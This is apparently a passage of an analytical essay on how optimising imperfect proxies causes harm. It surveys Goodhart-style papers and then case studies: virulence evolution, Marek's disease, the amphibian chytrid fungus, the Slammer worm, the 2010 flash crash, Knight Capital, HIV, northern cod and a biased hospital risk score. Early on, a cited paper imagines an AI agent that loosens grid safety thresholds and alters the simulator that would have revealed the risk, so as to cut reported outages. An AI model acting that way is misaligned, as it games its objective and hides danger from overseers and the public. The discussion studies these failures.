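Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem covers too few kinds of proxy. A proxy can include everything people value and still give the parts the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examine this case in a world where every attribute has a limit. The frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. If people place a very low value on some point of the frontier, there is a proxy that counts every attribute, always gives a higher score for more of each, and leads to that point. In their example, a restaurant's software counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it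 may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

They also study proxies that are right almost everywhere. At a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, a proxy could match people's judgements of three settings but give its top score to the fourth, in which two trains collide, so a thorough optimiser would choose that setting. In a continuous world, however small the permitted error, some proxy stays within it and still gives its highest score to the worst state.

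Cross and colleagues stress that they prove such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The result also may not apply to weak optimisers, because the paper's definition of an optimiser requires it to find the best state eventually, wherever it is. A process that improves by small steps might never find one isolated mistake. Badly weighted attributes are a more realistic danger for that kind of process, because it can reach the wrong part of a frontier gradually.

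Another group of papers treats a measure as the true goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and looks at the cases that score highest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score among the top cases goes with a lower value of the goal. The paper suggests that this could affect almost any algorithm that alters a complex environment, with or without machine learning. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that the harm is prevented when extreme errors are rare and errors are independent of the goal. In both results, the danger depends on the measure the optimiser targets rather than on the optimiser's intelligence.

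The most direct challenge comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), who argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the danger comes from competence. They study agents rewarded for outcomes, regardless of the actions that produce them. Under their conditions, a fully capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its proxy objective contains an impractical amount of information about what people want, whereas random or simple behaviour is safe. They imagine an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is asked to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds and alters the simulator that would have revealed the risk. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. They also prove that if capability is limited by the right amount, an agent with even a poor proxy can leave people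 better off than they would be with no agent.

This is good support for premise 2, but it covers less than it appears to. The harmless agent in Marklund and colleagues' model knows nothing about its environment. Natural selection has no foresight either, yet by keeping what works and discarding the rest, it accumulates a great deal of information about the environment over many generations. Marklund and colleagues limit capability by penalising behaviour for departing from a harmless starting point, but a process without foresight can also depart a long way from its starting point if it runs for long enough. Low capability limits the damage in their sense only if it also keeps the optimisation short.

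### Pathogens that kill too quickly

Disease may be a better example of a limit that comes from the optimiser itself. A pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection should restrain the harm without outside help. Biologists once concluded from this that pathogens tend to become harmless. *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* recounts how Anderson and May, and separately Ewald, challenged that view in the 1980s with what is now called the trade-off hypothesis.

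The argument starts from the reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* gives it for a simple model as

R₀ = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

Here β is the transmission rate, S is the density of hosts that can catch the disease, μ is the death rate from other causes, ν is the death rate from the infection (its virulence) and γ is the recovery rate. The numerator is the number of new infections an infected host causes per day, and 1/(μ + ν + γ) is the average number of days the infection lasts. If virulence did not benefit the pathogen, selection would reduce ν to zero. But a pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host tends to spread more readily and do more damage, so β and ν rise together.

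The outcome depends on how transmission rises with virulence. Suppose the host's background death rate μ and recovery rate γ add up to 0.1 per day, and an infected host causes 2√ν new infections per day, with diminishing returns from extra virulence ν. R₀ is then 1.8 when ν is 0.01, 3.2 when ν is 0.1 and 1.8 again when ν is 1, so selection favours the middle value. If new infections rose in direct proportion to ν instead, R₀ would keep increasing and selection would favour the deadliest strain available.

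Even at the middle value, ν = 0.1, half the infected hosts die of the disease. Selection settles at the level where the pathogen spreads best, which may be terrible for the host.

The evidence supports part of the theory. The first evidence came from myxoma virus in rabbits, as *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* describes, and *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* lists support from malaria, HIV and parasites of water fleas and butterflies. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* found that bacterial strains that caused more swelling around the eyes also spread faster to uninfected animals. These findings show that virulence and transmission can rise together. The restraint also requires the gains in transmission to shrink as virulence rises, which few studies have tested, according to *The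 virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*. For parasites that spread through the environment, *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies and found no common relationship.

### Marek's disease

The restraint works only while the host's death limits the pathogen's spread, and people can remove that limit by accident. A vaccine that prevents both disease and transmission gives a pathogen nothing to adapt to. A "leaky" vaccine keeps the host alive but still lets it catch and spread the infection. In the worked example, suppose a leaky vaccine cuts deaths from the infection to a tenth and changes nothing else. A strain with ν = 5 has an R₀ of 0.9 among unvaccinated hosts, so it dies out, but an R₀ of 7.5 among vaccinated ones. The most successful strain now has ν = 1 and kills unvaccinated hosts ten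 times as fast as the strain that was most successful before the vaccine.

*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea on Marek's disease, a viral infection that causes paralysis and tumours in chickens. Farmers have used leaky vaccines against it since 1970. In the first experiment, the team infected one vaccinated and one unvaccinated group of 20 chicks with each of five strains of the virus. The mildest strain killed 60% of the unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days. Only a few vaccinated birds died, late in the experiment.

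The team also measured the virus in the dust the birds shed. On any given day, vaccinated birds shed less virus than unvaccinated birds with the same strain. But unvaccinated birds with the deadliest strains died before they had shed much, while vaccinated birds went on shedding for weeks. Vaccination therefore raised the total output of the deadliest strain by several orders of magnitude, to more than that of the mildest strain.

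In a second experiment, the team housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated companions to test whether this virus spread. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two deadliest strains died within ten days, and no companion caught the disease. Vaccinated birds infected with these strains lived for 30 days or more, and every companion became infected and died. A slightly less lethal strain, which took six days longer to kill all the unvaccinated birds, infected every companion even without vaccination. Rapid death therefore stopped only the most lethal strains from spreading, and vaccination removed that limit.

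Read and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show that vaccination made the virus deadlier in the first place. More severe forms of the disease had appeared by the 1950s, before any vaccine, and *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* points to the crowding of large flocks as a possible cause. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, question how widely the theory applies, because it relies on a particular form of trade-off and factors other than the host's death can limit transmission. *Livestock disease resilience*, a review, describes later experiments in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill when they caught the virus from vaccinated companions, probably because they received a smaller dose. That benefit matters most for strains that would have spread anyway, because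 for strains that kill too fast to spread without vaccination, Read and colleagues are comparing infection with no infection.

This case shows that a limit on the damage can look like a property of the virus even though it depends on how long an infected chicken lives. It is not an argument against the vaccine, which greatly reduced the poultry industry's losses.

### The fungus that kills amphibians

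The restraint can also fail without human help when a pathogen infects several species. Suppose it spreads well among common frogs and sometimes infects a rare species that hardly ever passes it on. Killing the rare frogs within a day barely reduces its spread, so selection does not make it less deadly to them. The common frogs are a reservoir that keeps the pathogen going while the rare species disappears. With only one host, infections would become less frequent as that host became scarce, but the reservoir removes this protection too.

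*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, a chytrid fungus that infects the skin of amphibians, has an exceptionally wide range of hosts. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that researchers had tested 2,525 of the more than 8,400 known amphibian species and found it in 1,375. They had also found it in 93 of the 134 countries where they had looked. People probably helped it spread, since, as *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* notes, infected animals have turned up in pet shops.

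For years nobody knew that the fungus was responsible. Reports of severe declines multiplied in the 1980s, according to *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines*, and a world congress of herpetologists acknowledged the problem in 1989. Scientists still disagreed about whether the declines were natural fluctuations, partly because few people had monitored amphibian populations before 1980. Many species were also vanishing from places where the habitat looked untouched. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, a field biologist recalls returning to a protected site in Central America in December 1996, when the weather was ideal and the forest intact, and finding frogs that died in the researchers' hands. The team collected dozens of dead and dying animals but could not tell whether the cause was disease, pollution or something else. Joyce Longcore and colleagues described the fungus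 soon afterwards, from animals that had died at the United States National Zoo.

*Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of the damage, linking the fungus to the decline of at least 500 species, including 90 confirmed or presumed extinct. In a 2020 comment in *Science*, Lambert and colleagues argued that the data and methods behind the count were deficient, and Scheele and colleagues defended it. Part of the difficulty is attributing declines to the fungus, since habitat loss, pollution and other diseases also harm amphibians, and a species that vanished before anyone knew about the fungus may have left no specimens to test. Patchy sampling could also make the estimate too low.

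If the estimate is about right, the fungus has so far contributed to the extinction of roughly 1% of known amphibian species. Killing its hosts puts the fungus at a disadvantage, but this did not prevent the loss of those 90 species. The harm also reaches animals that the fungus does not infect, because amphibians are food for some species and eat others.

Removing the fungus will not bring these species back once they are extinct, because no animals are left to breed. Selection will not produce them again either, because each resulted from a long and particular history. Where a few animals survive in captivity, conservationists can try to release their descendants, but the fungus often persists in the old habitat on species that tolerate it. Released animals can also carry infections they picked up in captivity into the wild.

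## When harm grows faster than the response

The chytrid fungus spread for years before anyone identified it. A faster harm can do as much damage even when people can see it, because they still need time to act. The three-number model of bounded, visible and correctable harm left out this delay. With the delay included, a harm that people can both see and stop may still reach everything it can affect before they stop it.

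### How much harm a delay allows

Suppose a harm starts at level h₀ and doubles at regular intervals of length T. If the response delay is D, the harm at the moment of stopping is

h₀ × 2^(D/T)

or the whole of the substrate, if that is smaller. For example, if one infected machine becomes two after an hour, and the number keeps doubling every hour, a response that takes 10 hours finds 1,024 infected machines. A response that takes 20 hours would find over a million, but on a network of 50,000 machines it finds all 50,000, and the last few hours of delay make no difference.

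Doubling the delay squares the growth factor, from about a thousand to about a million in this example. Halving the starting harm gives people only one more doubling time to respond. A response quick enough for one process may therefore be useless against a faster process that does the same thing.

### Why a delayed response can fail at any strength

The formula assumes that the response, when it comes, stops the process completely. Many responses instead adjust their effort to the size of the problem, and for these a delay can do more than let the harm grow. Suppose people respond in proportion to a reading that is τ days old. The harm h then changes at the rate

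dh/dt = a·h(t) − g·h(t − τ)

where a is the growth rate from the earlier model and g is the strength of the response. As before, g has to exceed a to bring the harm down. But if g is too big, people keep pushing hard after the harm has fallen, because they are still acting on the old, higher reading. They overshoot, ease off too late, and set off swings that get larger each time.

The upper limit on g is the strength at which the swings neither grow nor fade. Substituting a steady oscillation of frequency ω into the equation gives a = g·cos(ωτ) and ω = g·sin(ωτ). Writing θ for ωτ and dividing the second equation by the first gives

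tan θ / θ = 1/(a·τ)

and the upper limit is g = a/cos θ. For angles between zero and a right angle, tan θ / θ is always greater than 1, so a solution exists only if a·τ is less than 1. As a·τ approaches 1, θ shrinks towards zero and the upper limit falls to a, which is also the lower limit. Beyond that point no strength of response will work. Since a is about 0.69 divided by the doubling time, the delay has to be under about 1.44 doubling times.

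With a = 0.1 per day and a reading that is five days old, the strength must be between 0.1 and about 0.25. When the reading is nine days old, the strength must be between 0.1 and about 0.117, which leaves little room for error. At ten days, no strength works.

This condition applies most directly to quantities that people want to hold at a set level, such as a temperature or a price, because these can be too high or too low. A count of infected machines cannot fall below zero, so a response strong enough to overshoot might eliminate the infection, provided it missed no copies. People can also tolerate a longer delay if they use the old reading to estimate the current harm, although errors in the estimate grow with the harm.

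The condition doesn't apply to a complete off switch, because the switch's effect doesn't depend on a measurement of the harm. Nobody has to decide how strong the response should be, and pressing the switch again after the process has stopped does nothing, so it cannot overshoot. The emergency message at Xerox worked like this. The delay still determines how much damage occurs before people use the switch, but not whether the switch works.

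The switch has to reach every copy. If it stops 99% of them and the rest keep doubling, the process returns to its former size in fewer than seven doubling times.

### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It infected computers running Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program, through a flaw that a security researcher had found the previous July. Each copy sent itself to random Internet addresses, and any vulnerable machine that received it began doing the same (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003).

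An earlier worm, Code Red, also picked addresses at random, but it had to open a connection and wait for a reply before it could infect a machine. Slammer needed no reply because its whole program, only 376 bytes long, fit in a single packet. An infected machine could therefore send copies as fast as its Internet connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second in the early stages. The same team's technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute.

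The scanning rate gives a rough check on that estimate. With about 75,000 vulnerable machines among some 4.3 billion possible addresses, a copy sending 4,000 packets a second would find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the infection would double about every 10 seconds. The technical report also gives a rate of seven new infections per copy per minute, which it treats as equivalent to a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, though under continuous growth that rate would give about six seconds. The conclusion is the same for all these doubling times, because each is far shorter than the time any human response would take.

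| | Doubling time | Longest delay a proportional response can tolerate | Growth during a one-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm growing at 0.1 per day | 6.9 days | 10 days | 0.4% |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 53 minutes | about threefold |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | fills its substrate |

At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one copy would become two million in three minutes, after about 21 doublings. Sixteen doublings, which take a little over two minutes, would have been nearly enough to infect every vulnerable machine. Slammer took longer because it could not sustain that rate. After about three minutes it was sending over 55 million packets a second across the Internet, and many networks had no capacity left to carry more. Copies also sent more and more of their packets to machines that were already infected. Even so, Moore and colleagues found that Slammer infected more than 90%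 of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which is a minimum because their monitors could not detect every copy.

Code Red infected more machines, over 359,000 in a day, although it spread far more slowly. The number of vulnerable machines limited both worms, and their speed affected how much time people had to intervene.

Administrators responded quickly to Slammer, and many sites were blocking its packets within an hour. Conditions for blocking were close to ideal, because the packets were easy to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that little important traffic needed. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. Blocking relieved the congested networks but did not limit the spread, because even the earliest filters came long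 after Slammer had infected almost every machine it could.

The worm's traffic alone disrupted cash machines, airline flights and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, although the worm carried no instructions to destroy anything. It was easy to notice because it never stopped sending. Moore and colleagues point out that a version that fell silent after 10 minutes might have taken hours or days to identify, and could have stayed on many machines undetected. They conclude that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, and patched machines needed no emergency response.

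Slammer is weaker evidence about optimisers than about speed, because it only copied itself. It did not vary, keep what worked or find another route when administrators blocked its port. An equally fast optimiser that adapts could be harder to stop.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In one example from financial markets, an automatic response was fast enough for part of the problem. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American share trading, described the episode to a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. The Dow Jones index was already down about 3.9% on the day at 2:42 p.m. It lost another 5.5% in the next five minutes, then regained most of that loss in about a minute and a half.

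The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. A large investor had started an automated program at 2:32 to sell 75,000 of these contracts. An SEC adviser explained in a speech that the program had no limit on price or speed, so it sold faster than buyers could keep up (Berman, 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). That morning there had been offers to buy about 100,000 contracts. By 2:40 there were offers for only 15,000, and that number then halved roughly every minute, to about 1,000 some four minutes later.

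Part of the problem was that the shortage was hard to see. Offers close to the current price stayed steady, and so did the gap between buying and selling prices, which traders could watch as a sign of a healthy market. The shortage showed up only in the full list of orders, which regulators analysed afterwards.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business were unconvinced by the official account's emphasis on the sale of the 75,000 contracts. The dispute is over what started the fall, so the sequence of events is useful evidence either way.

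At 2:45:28 the E-mini fell 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. This triggered an automatic five-second pause, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony for CME Group, which runs the exchange. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, buyers were offering 1056.50, and CME Group reported that the price then rose by more than 40 points.

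The pause lasted five seconds, which gave new orders time to arrive but was too short for a committee to discuss a response. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though one episode isn't enough to establish that buyers would have stayed away without it.

The pause applied only to the futures market. Many individual shares had their worst moments later, while the E-mini was already recovering. Berman's team interviewed trading firms and found that many had cut back or stopped trading because prices were moving too fast and they no longer trusted their data. Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but the firms paused at different times and together removed the buyers that the market needed. Procter & Gamble, a huge consumer-goods company, fell by 36%, and some shares and funds traded for a penny. The Dow's total fall of 9.16% was too small to trigger the circuit breakers that would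 have halted the whole market.

The exchanges reversed some of these losses by cancelling trades in 326 securities. The cancelled trades were made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. Someone who had sold a $40 share for a penny got it back, but someone who had sold Procter & Gamble at its lowest price did not, because a 36% fall was too small to qualify. The index's recovery within minutes did not compensate everyone who had traded while it was down.

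### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, had a very different experience on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight was updating the system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician copied the new program to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new program reused the setting that had once switched on that function.

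The old function originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's request. In 2005, Knight moved the code that kept count and never retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

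Staff could have seen the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened at 9:30, but the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from. They also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system. Their first attempts to fix the problem included removing the new program from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run the old function as well, so the response, which reduces harm in the earlier model, increased it here.

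Knight's losses grew at a roughly steady rate, averaging about $10 million a minute, rather than doubling at regular intervals. The total was therefore roughly that rate multiplied by the delay, and a stop after five minutes would have cost about $50 million at the average rate. Delay does less damage under steady growth than under exponential growth, but Knight was losing money so fast that an ordinary delay in diagnosing a software fault nearly ruined the firm. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy. The SEC (2013) said the penalty was its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

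Knight had already lost a smaller sum, nearly $7.5 million, in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly went on using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The firm drew too narrow a lesson from the kind of early, visible failure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect owners to learn from.

This case is also limited evidence about optimisers, because an ordinary software error caused it. But it shows how much harm a short delay can do even when the process doesn't resist correction.

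### What circuit breakers and rate limits change

A circuit breaker mainly shortens the response delay, D, by letting a machine do the noticing and the first part of the acting. It can also hold the process still while people work out what to do. If the process makes no progress during a pause of length P, the harm when people finally stop it is

h₀ × 2^((D − P)/T)

for any pause shorter than the full delay. How much this helps depends on what happens during the pause. In a market, the wait can itself be a remedy, because buyers have time to place orders. A five-second pause in Slammer's spread would only have postponed everything by five seconds. Even a five-minute pause would have ended long before administrators had their filters in place.

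A rate limit lengthens the doubling time, T. Each computer infected by Slammer contacted about 4,000 addresses per second on average, and the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. If every computer on the Internet had been limited to one new address per second, the doubling time would have been more than nine hours, and filters installed within an hour would have been in place before the first doubling. Moore and colleagues recommended a related measure, in which critical networks prevent a few machines from using all the capacity.

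Partial coverage achieves much less. If 90% of vulnerable machines had the limit, the other 10% would keep sending at full speed, and the infection would still double about every 85 seconds. At 99% coverage it would double about every 14 minutes. The same program could be easy or impossible to contain, depending on how many network operators had adopted the limit.

People can also set a ceiling below the size of the substrate. The account in which Knight's unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions ended up at over 3,000 times that limit. At that morning's average pace, an automatic cut-off would have stopped trading after about one second.

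These measures can do harm, since a false alarm halts useful activity and an uncoordinated pause can move the trouble elsewhere. After the 2010 crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. Berman reported that the rule had paused trading in about a dozen stocks in its first few months. He judged the trial a success but warned that such limits treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause. Their effect also depends on the threshold, since a stock that fell by 9% every five minutes would lose about two thirds of its value in an hour without triggering the pause.

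## How large harms go unnoticed

Knight Capital's staff knew something was wrong within minutes of the market opening, though they could not find the cause. Other harms go unnoticed for years or decades, and most of the delay in responding to them is the time it takes to notice them.

A large harm can go unnoticed without anyone concealing it, even if the process causing it cannot deceive people or evolve past the tests they set for it. The damage may appear long after its cause, or be spread so thinly that no one loses enough to investigate. People may lack a comparison that would show them what is missing, or rely on a measure that the harmful activity itself keeps high. Nobody may consult the people who do feel the harm.

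### HIV before 1981

In June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control described five young men in Los Angeles with a rare form of pneumonia. This was the first published report of what became known as AIDS, and researchers isolated HIV, the virus that causes it, two years later. By then the virus had been spreading among people for about 60 years.

The evidence for that date is genetic. HIV makes copying errors at a roughly steady rate, so the differences between two samples indicate how long ago their lineages separated. If each lineage changes at a fraction r of the positions in its genetic sequence every year, two samples collected at the same time differ at a fraction

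d = 2·r·t

of positions, where t is the number of years since their common ancestor. The 2 is there because both lineages have been changing. For example, if r is 0.002 and two samples from 1985 differ at 26% of positions, then t is 65 years and the ancestor dates from 1920. Real analyses use many samples from different years, let the rate vary and correct for positions that have changed more than once.

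In *The early spread and epidemic ignition of HIV-1 in human populations*, Faria and colleagues (2014) applied methods of this kind to samples from central Africa and traced group M, the strain responsible for the pandemic, to Kinshasa in about 1920. They also found that group M and a related strain, group O, grew at similar rates until about 1960, when group M began to spread much faster. *Enhanced Heterosexual Transmission Hypothesis for the Origin of Pandemic HIV-1* combines genetics with stored blood samples and the histories of early African patients, and concludes that Kinshasa was the main centre of the epidemic by 1950. The closest relatives of group M infect chimpanzees in southeast Cameroon, so the virus probably crossed to people there.

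Dates for particular strains are much less certain than this overall picture. *The Role of Phylogenetics in Discerning HIV-1 Mixing among Vulnerable Populations*, a review of genetic studies, gives one estimate that a strain spread from the Congo in 1958, with a range from 1934 to 1973. Even the latest year in that range is eight years before 1981. In *Recombinant Viruses and Early Global HIV-1 Epidemic*, Kalish, Robbins and colleagues (2004) studied strains from Kinshasa and concluded that the city's epidemic was mature by the mid-1980s, when doctors had just begun to look for it.

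Part of the explanation is that an untreated person typically stays fairly well for about ten years after infection. In a growing epidemic, a lag of this length also makes the harm look smaller than it is. Suppose infections double every T years and everyone falls ill L years after infection. The people who have fallen ill so far are those who caught the virus at least L years ago, so the number of infections for every illness is

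2^(L/T)

When an infection takes ten years to cause illness and the number of people infected doubles every three years, about ten people have been infected for each one who has fallen ill. A health service that counted every patient would therefore miss about nine in ten infections.

The lag cannot explain all 60 years, because people who caught the virus in the 1920s would have fallen ill by the 1940s. Early cases were few, and AIDS kills mainly through other infections. Some of these, such as tuberculosis, were already common in Kinshasa, so doctors had no reason to suspect a new cause. In Los Angeles, the same immune damage led to a pneumonia that doctors almost never saw in healthy young men. They therefore noticed the disease there, far from where it had done most of its early damage.

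The long lag may also be a result of selection, which can favour a slow disease for the same reason that it works against one that kills too quickly. The delay in noticing would then be a side effect of a trait that helped the virus spread.

### Northern cod

Northern cod, found off Newfoundland and Labrador, once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to the Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The stock recovered for a time in the 1980s and then collapsed. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, and the spawning stock reached its lowest recorded level in 1995.

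Nobody can count the fish in the sea, so managers have to estimate. A cheap way to do this is to use the fleet's catch per unit of effort, such as tonnes of cod per hour of trawling. If boats fished at random, half as many fish would mean half the catch per hour. But captains go where the fish are, and sonar helps them find the densest shoals, so their catch reflects the density of fish in those places. Suppose the stock, N, occupies an area that shrinks as the fish become scarcer, in proportion to N^(1 − β). The density is N divided by that area, which gives

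catch per unit of effort = q·N^β

where q depends on the gear. When β is 1, the area stays the same and the gauge is accurate. When β is between 0 and 1, the gauge falls more slowly than the stock, which is known as hyperstability. The effect is large even for moderate values of β:

| β | Catch per unit of effort after the stock has fallen by 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% of its former level |
| 0.5 | 32% |
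| 0.2 | 63% |
| 0 | 100% |

Each 1% fall in the stock lowers the reading by only about β%, so a manager who assumed that β was 1 when it was really 0.2 would think the stock had fallen by about a third when nine tenths of the fish had gone. This differs from the three-number model, in which the reading either reflected the harm or did not.

For northern cod, the catch rate was a worse gauge of the stock than in any row of the table. Rose and Kulka found that the remaining fish gathered in dense concentrations and the fleet followed them, so the catch rate rose while the stock fell, as if β were negative (*Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries: how catch-per-unit-effort increased as the northern cod (Gadus morhua) declined*, 1999).

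Such an overestimate also makes overfishing worse. A catch of 100,000 tonnes removes a tenth of a stock of one million tonnes, but half of a stock of 200,000. If managers see a steady catch rate and leave the quota unchanged, the fleet takes a larger share of the shrinking stock every year.

The optimiser here is the fishing industry. Captains who found more fish earned more, and others copied their methods and equipment. As captains got better at finding fish, the catch rate became less informative about how many were left. Fishermen who worked close to the shore with fixed nets and traps could not follow the shoals in the same way. During the 1980s they complained that their catches were falling, but for most of the decade this had little effect on the quotas. Government research vessels also measured the stock. They sample according to a plan, whether or not cod are expected there, but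 their results vary a good deal from year to year.

Better measurement might not have saved the stock, because fishing was not the only cause of the collapse. The Canadian Science Advisory Secretariat also points to extreme cold and the loss in 1991 of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. It estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose so sharply around 1992 that, at the peak rate, only about 8% of adult cod would have survived a year even without fishing. Accurate measurements would still have given managers an earlier reason to cut the catch.

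The commercial fishery stayed closed for 32 years, although limited fishing near the shore continued in most of those years. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* reports that the government reopened it in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised the quota to 38,000 in 2025. The quota for 2026–27 is 59,000 tonnes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*.

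The latest assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a range of 423,000 to 696,000, and gives a 70% probability that it is in what Canada calls the Healthy Zone. The stock has grown, but according to the assessment its status has improved more than the growth in biomass would justify, because scientists have also lowered the thresholds. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected to the new quota on grounds of long-term sustainability. The assessment's projection closest to that quota, for removals of about 64,000 tonnes a year, gives a 44% chance that the stock will shrink by 2029, compared with 21% if nobody fishes.

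Managers still have trouble with a measure that depends on fishing. Scientists tag cod and use the tags that fishermen return to estimate what share of the stock people catch. Catches have risen recently but tag returns have not. Either the fleet is taking a smaller share than the other data imply, or fewer people are sending tags back. The assessment leaves out all tagging data since 2020 because the cause is unknown.

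### A health score with a missing comparison

A gauge can also accurately measure the wrong quantity. Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scoring systems to decide who gets them. The industry estimates that such systems score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

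The system's developers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, as a proxy for how ill the patient would be. It did not use race as an input. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients because they received less care. A system that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

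The system passed the obvious check of comparing its predictions with what happened. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were similar, at $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who compared the scores only with the bills, and not with patients' health, would have found little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues could make that comparison because they worked with a large academic hospital and had the system's inputs, its scores, its training target and the patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a commercial product. The study's data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme once their score reached the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

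A simulation estimated how this affected places by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Human review corrected little of the bias. The hospital also asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who eventually joined were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. The doctors reviewed patients one at a time, and the bias only becomes obvious when someone compares large groups.

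When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data and training method but changed the target from cost to an index that combined cost with health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

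That figure describes a trial version of the system, so it isn't evidence that patients received better care. The measure of health may also miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who see doctors less often, which would make the original bias look smaller than it was. Laboratory results support the main finding, because Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same scores.

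This harm was hidden but bounded. The score decided who got extra help, so the number of places limited how much help it could misdirect, and nobody lost ordinary care because of it. The harm could be corrected for future patients with modest effort, by choosing another target and retraining the model. Adjusting the scores by hand would have been less durable, because retraining on cost would have brought the error back. Less could be done for past patients, since a new score cannot undo the damage from years of poorly controlled diabetes.

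The patients were unlikely to raise the alarm. Many people did not know such systems existed, and someone who never heard about a place in the programme had no reason to complain about not getting one.

### Pricing software and small losses

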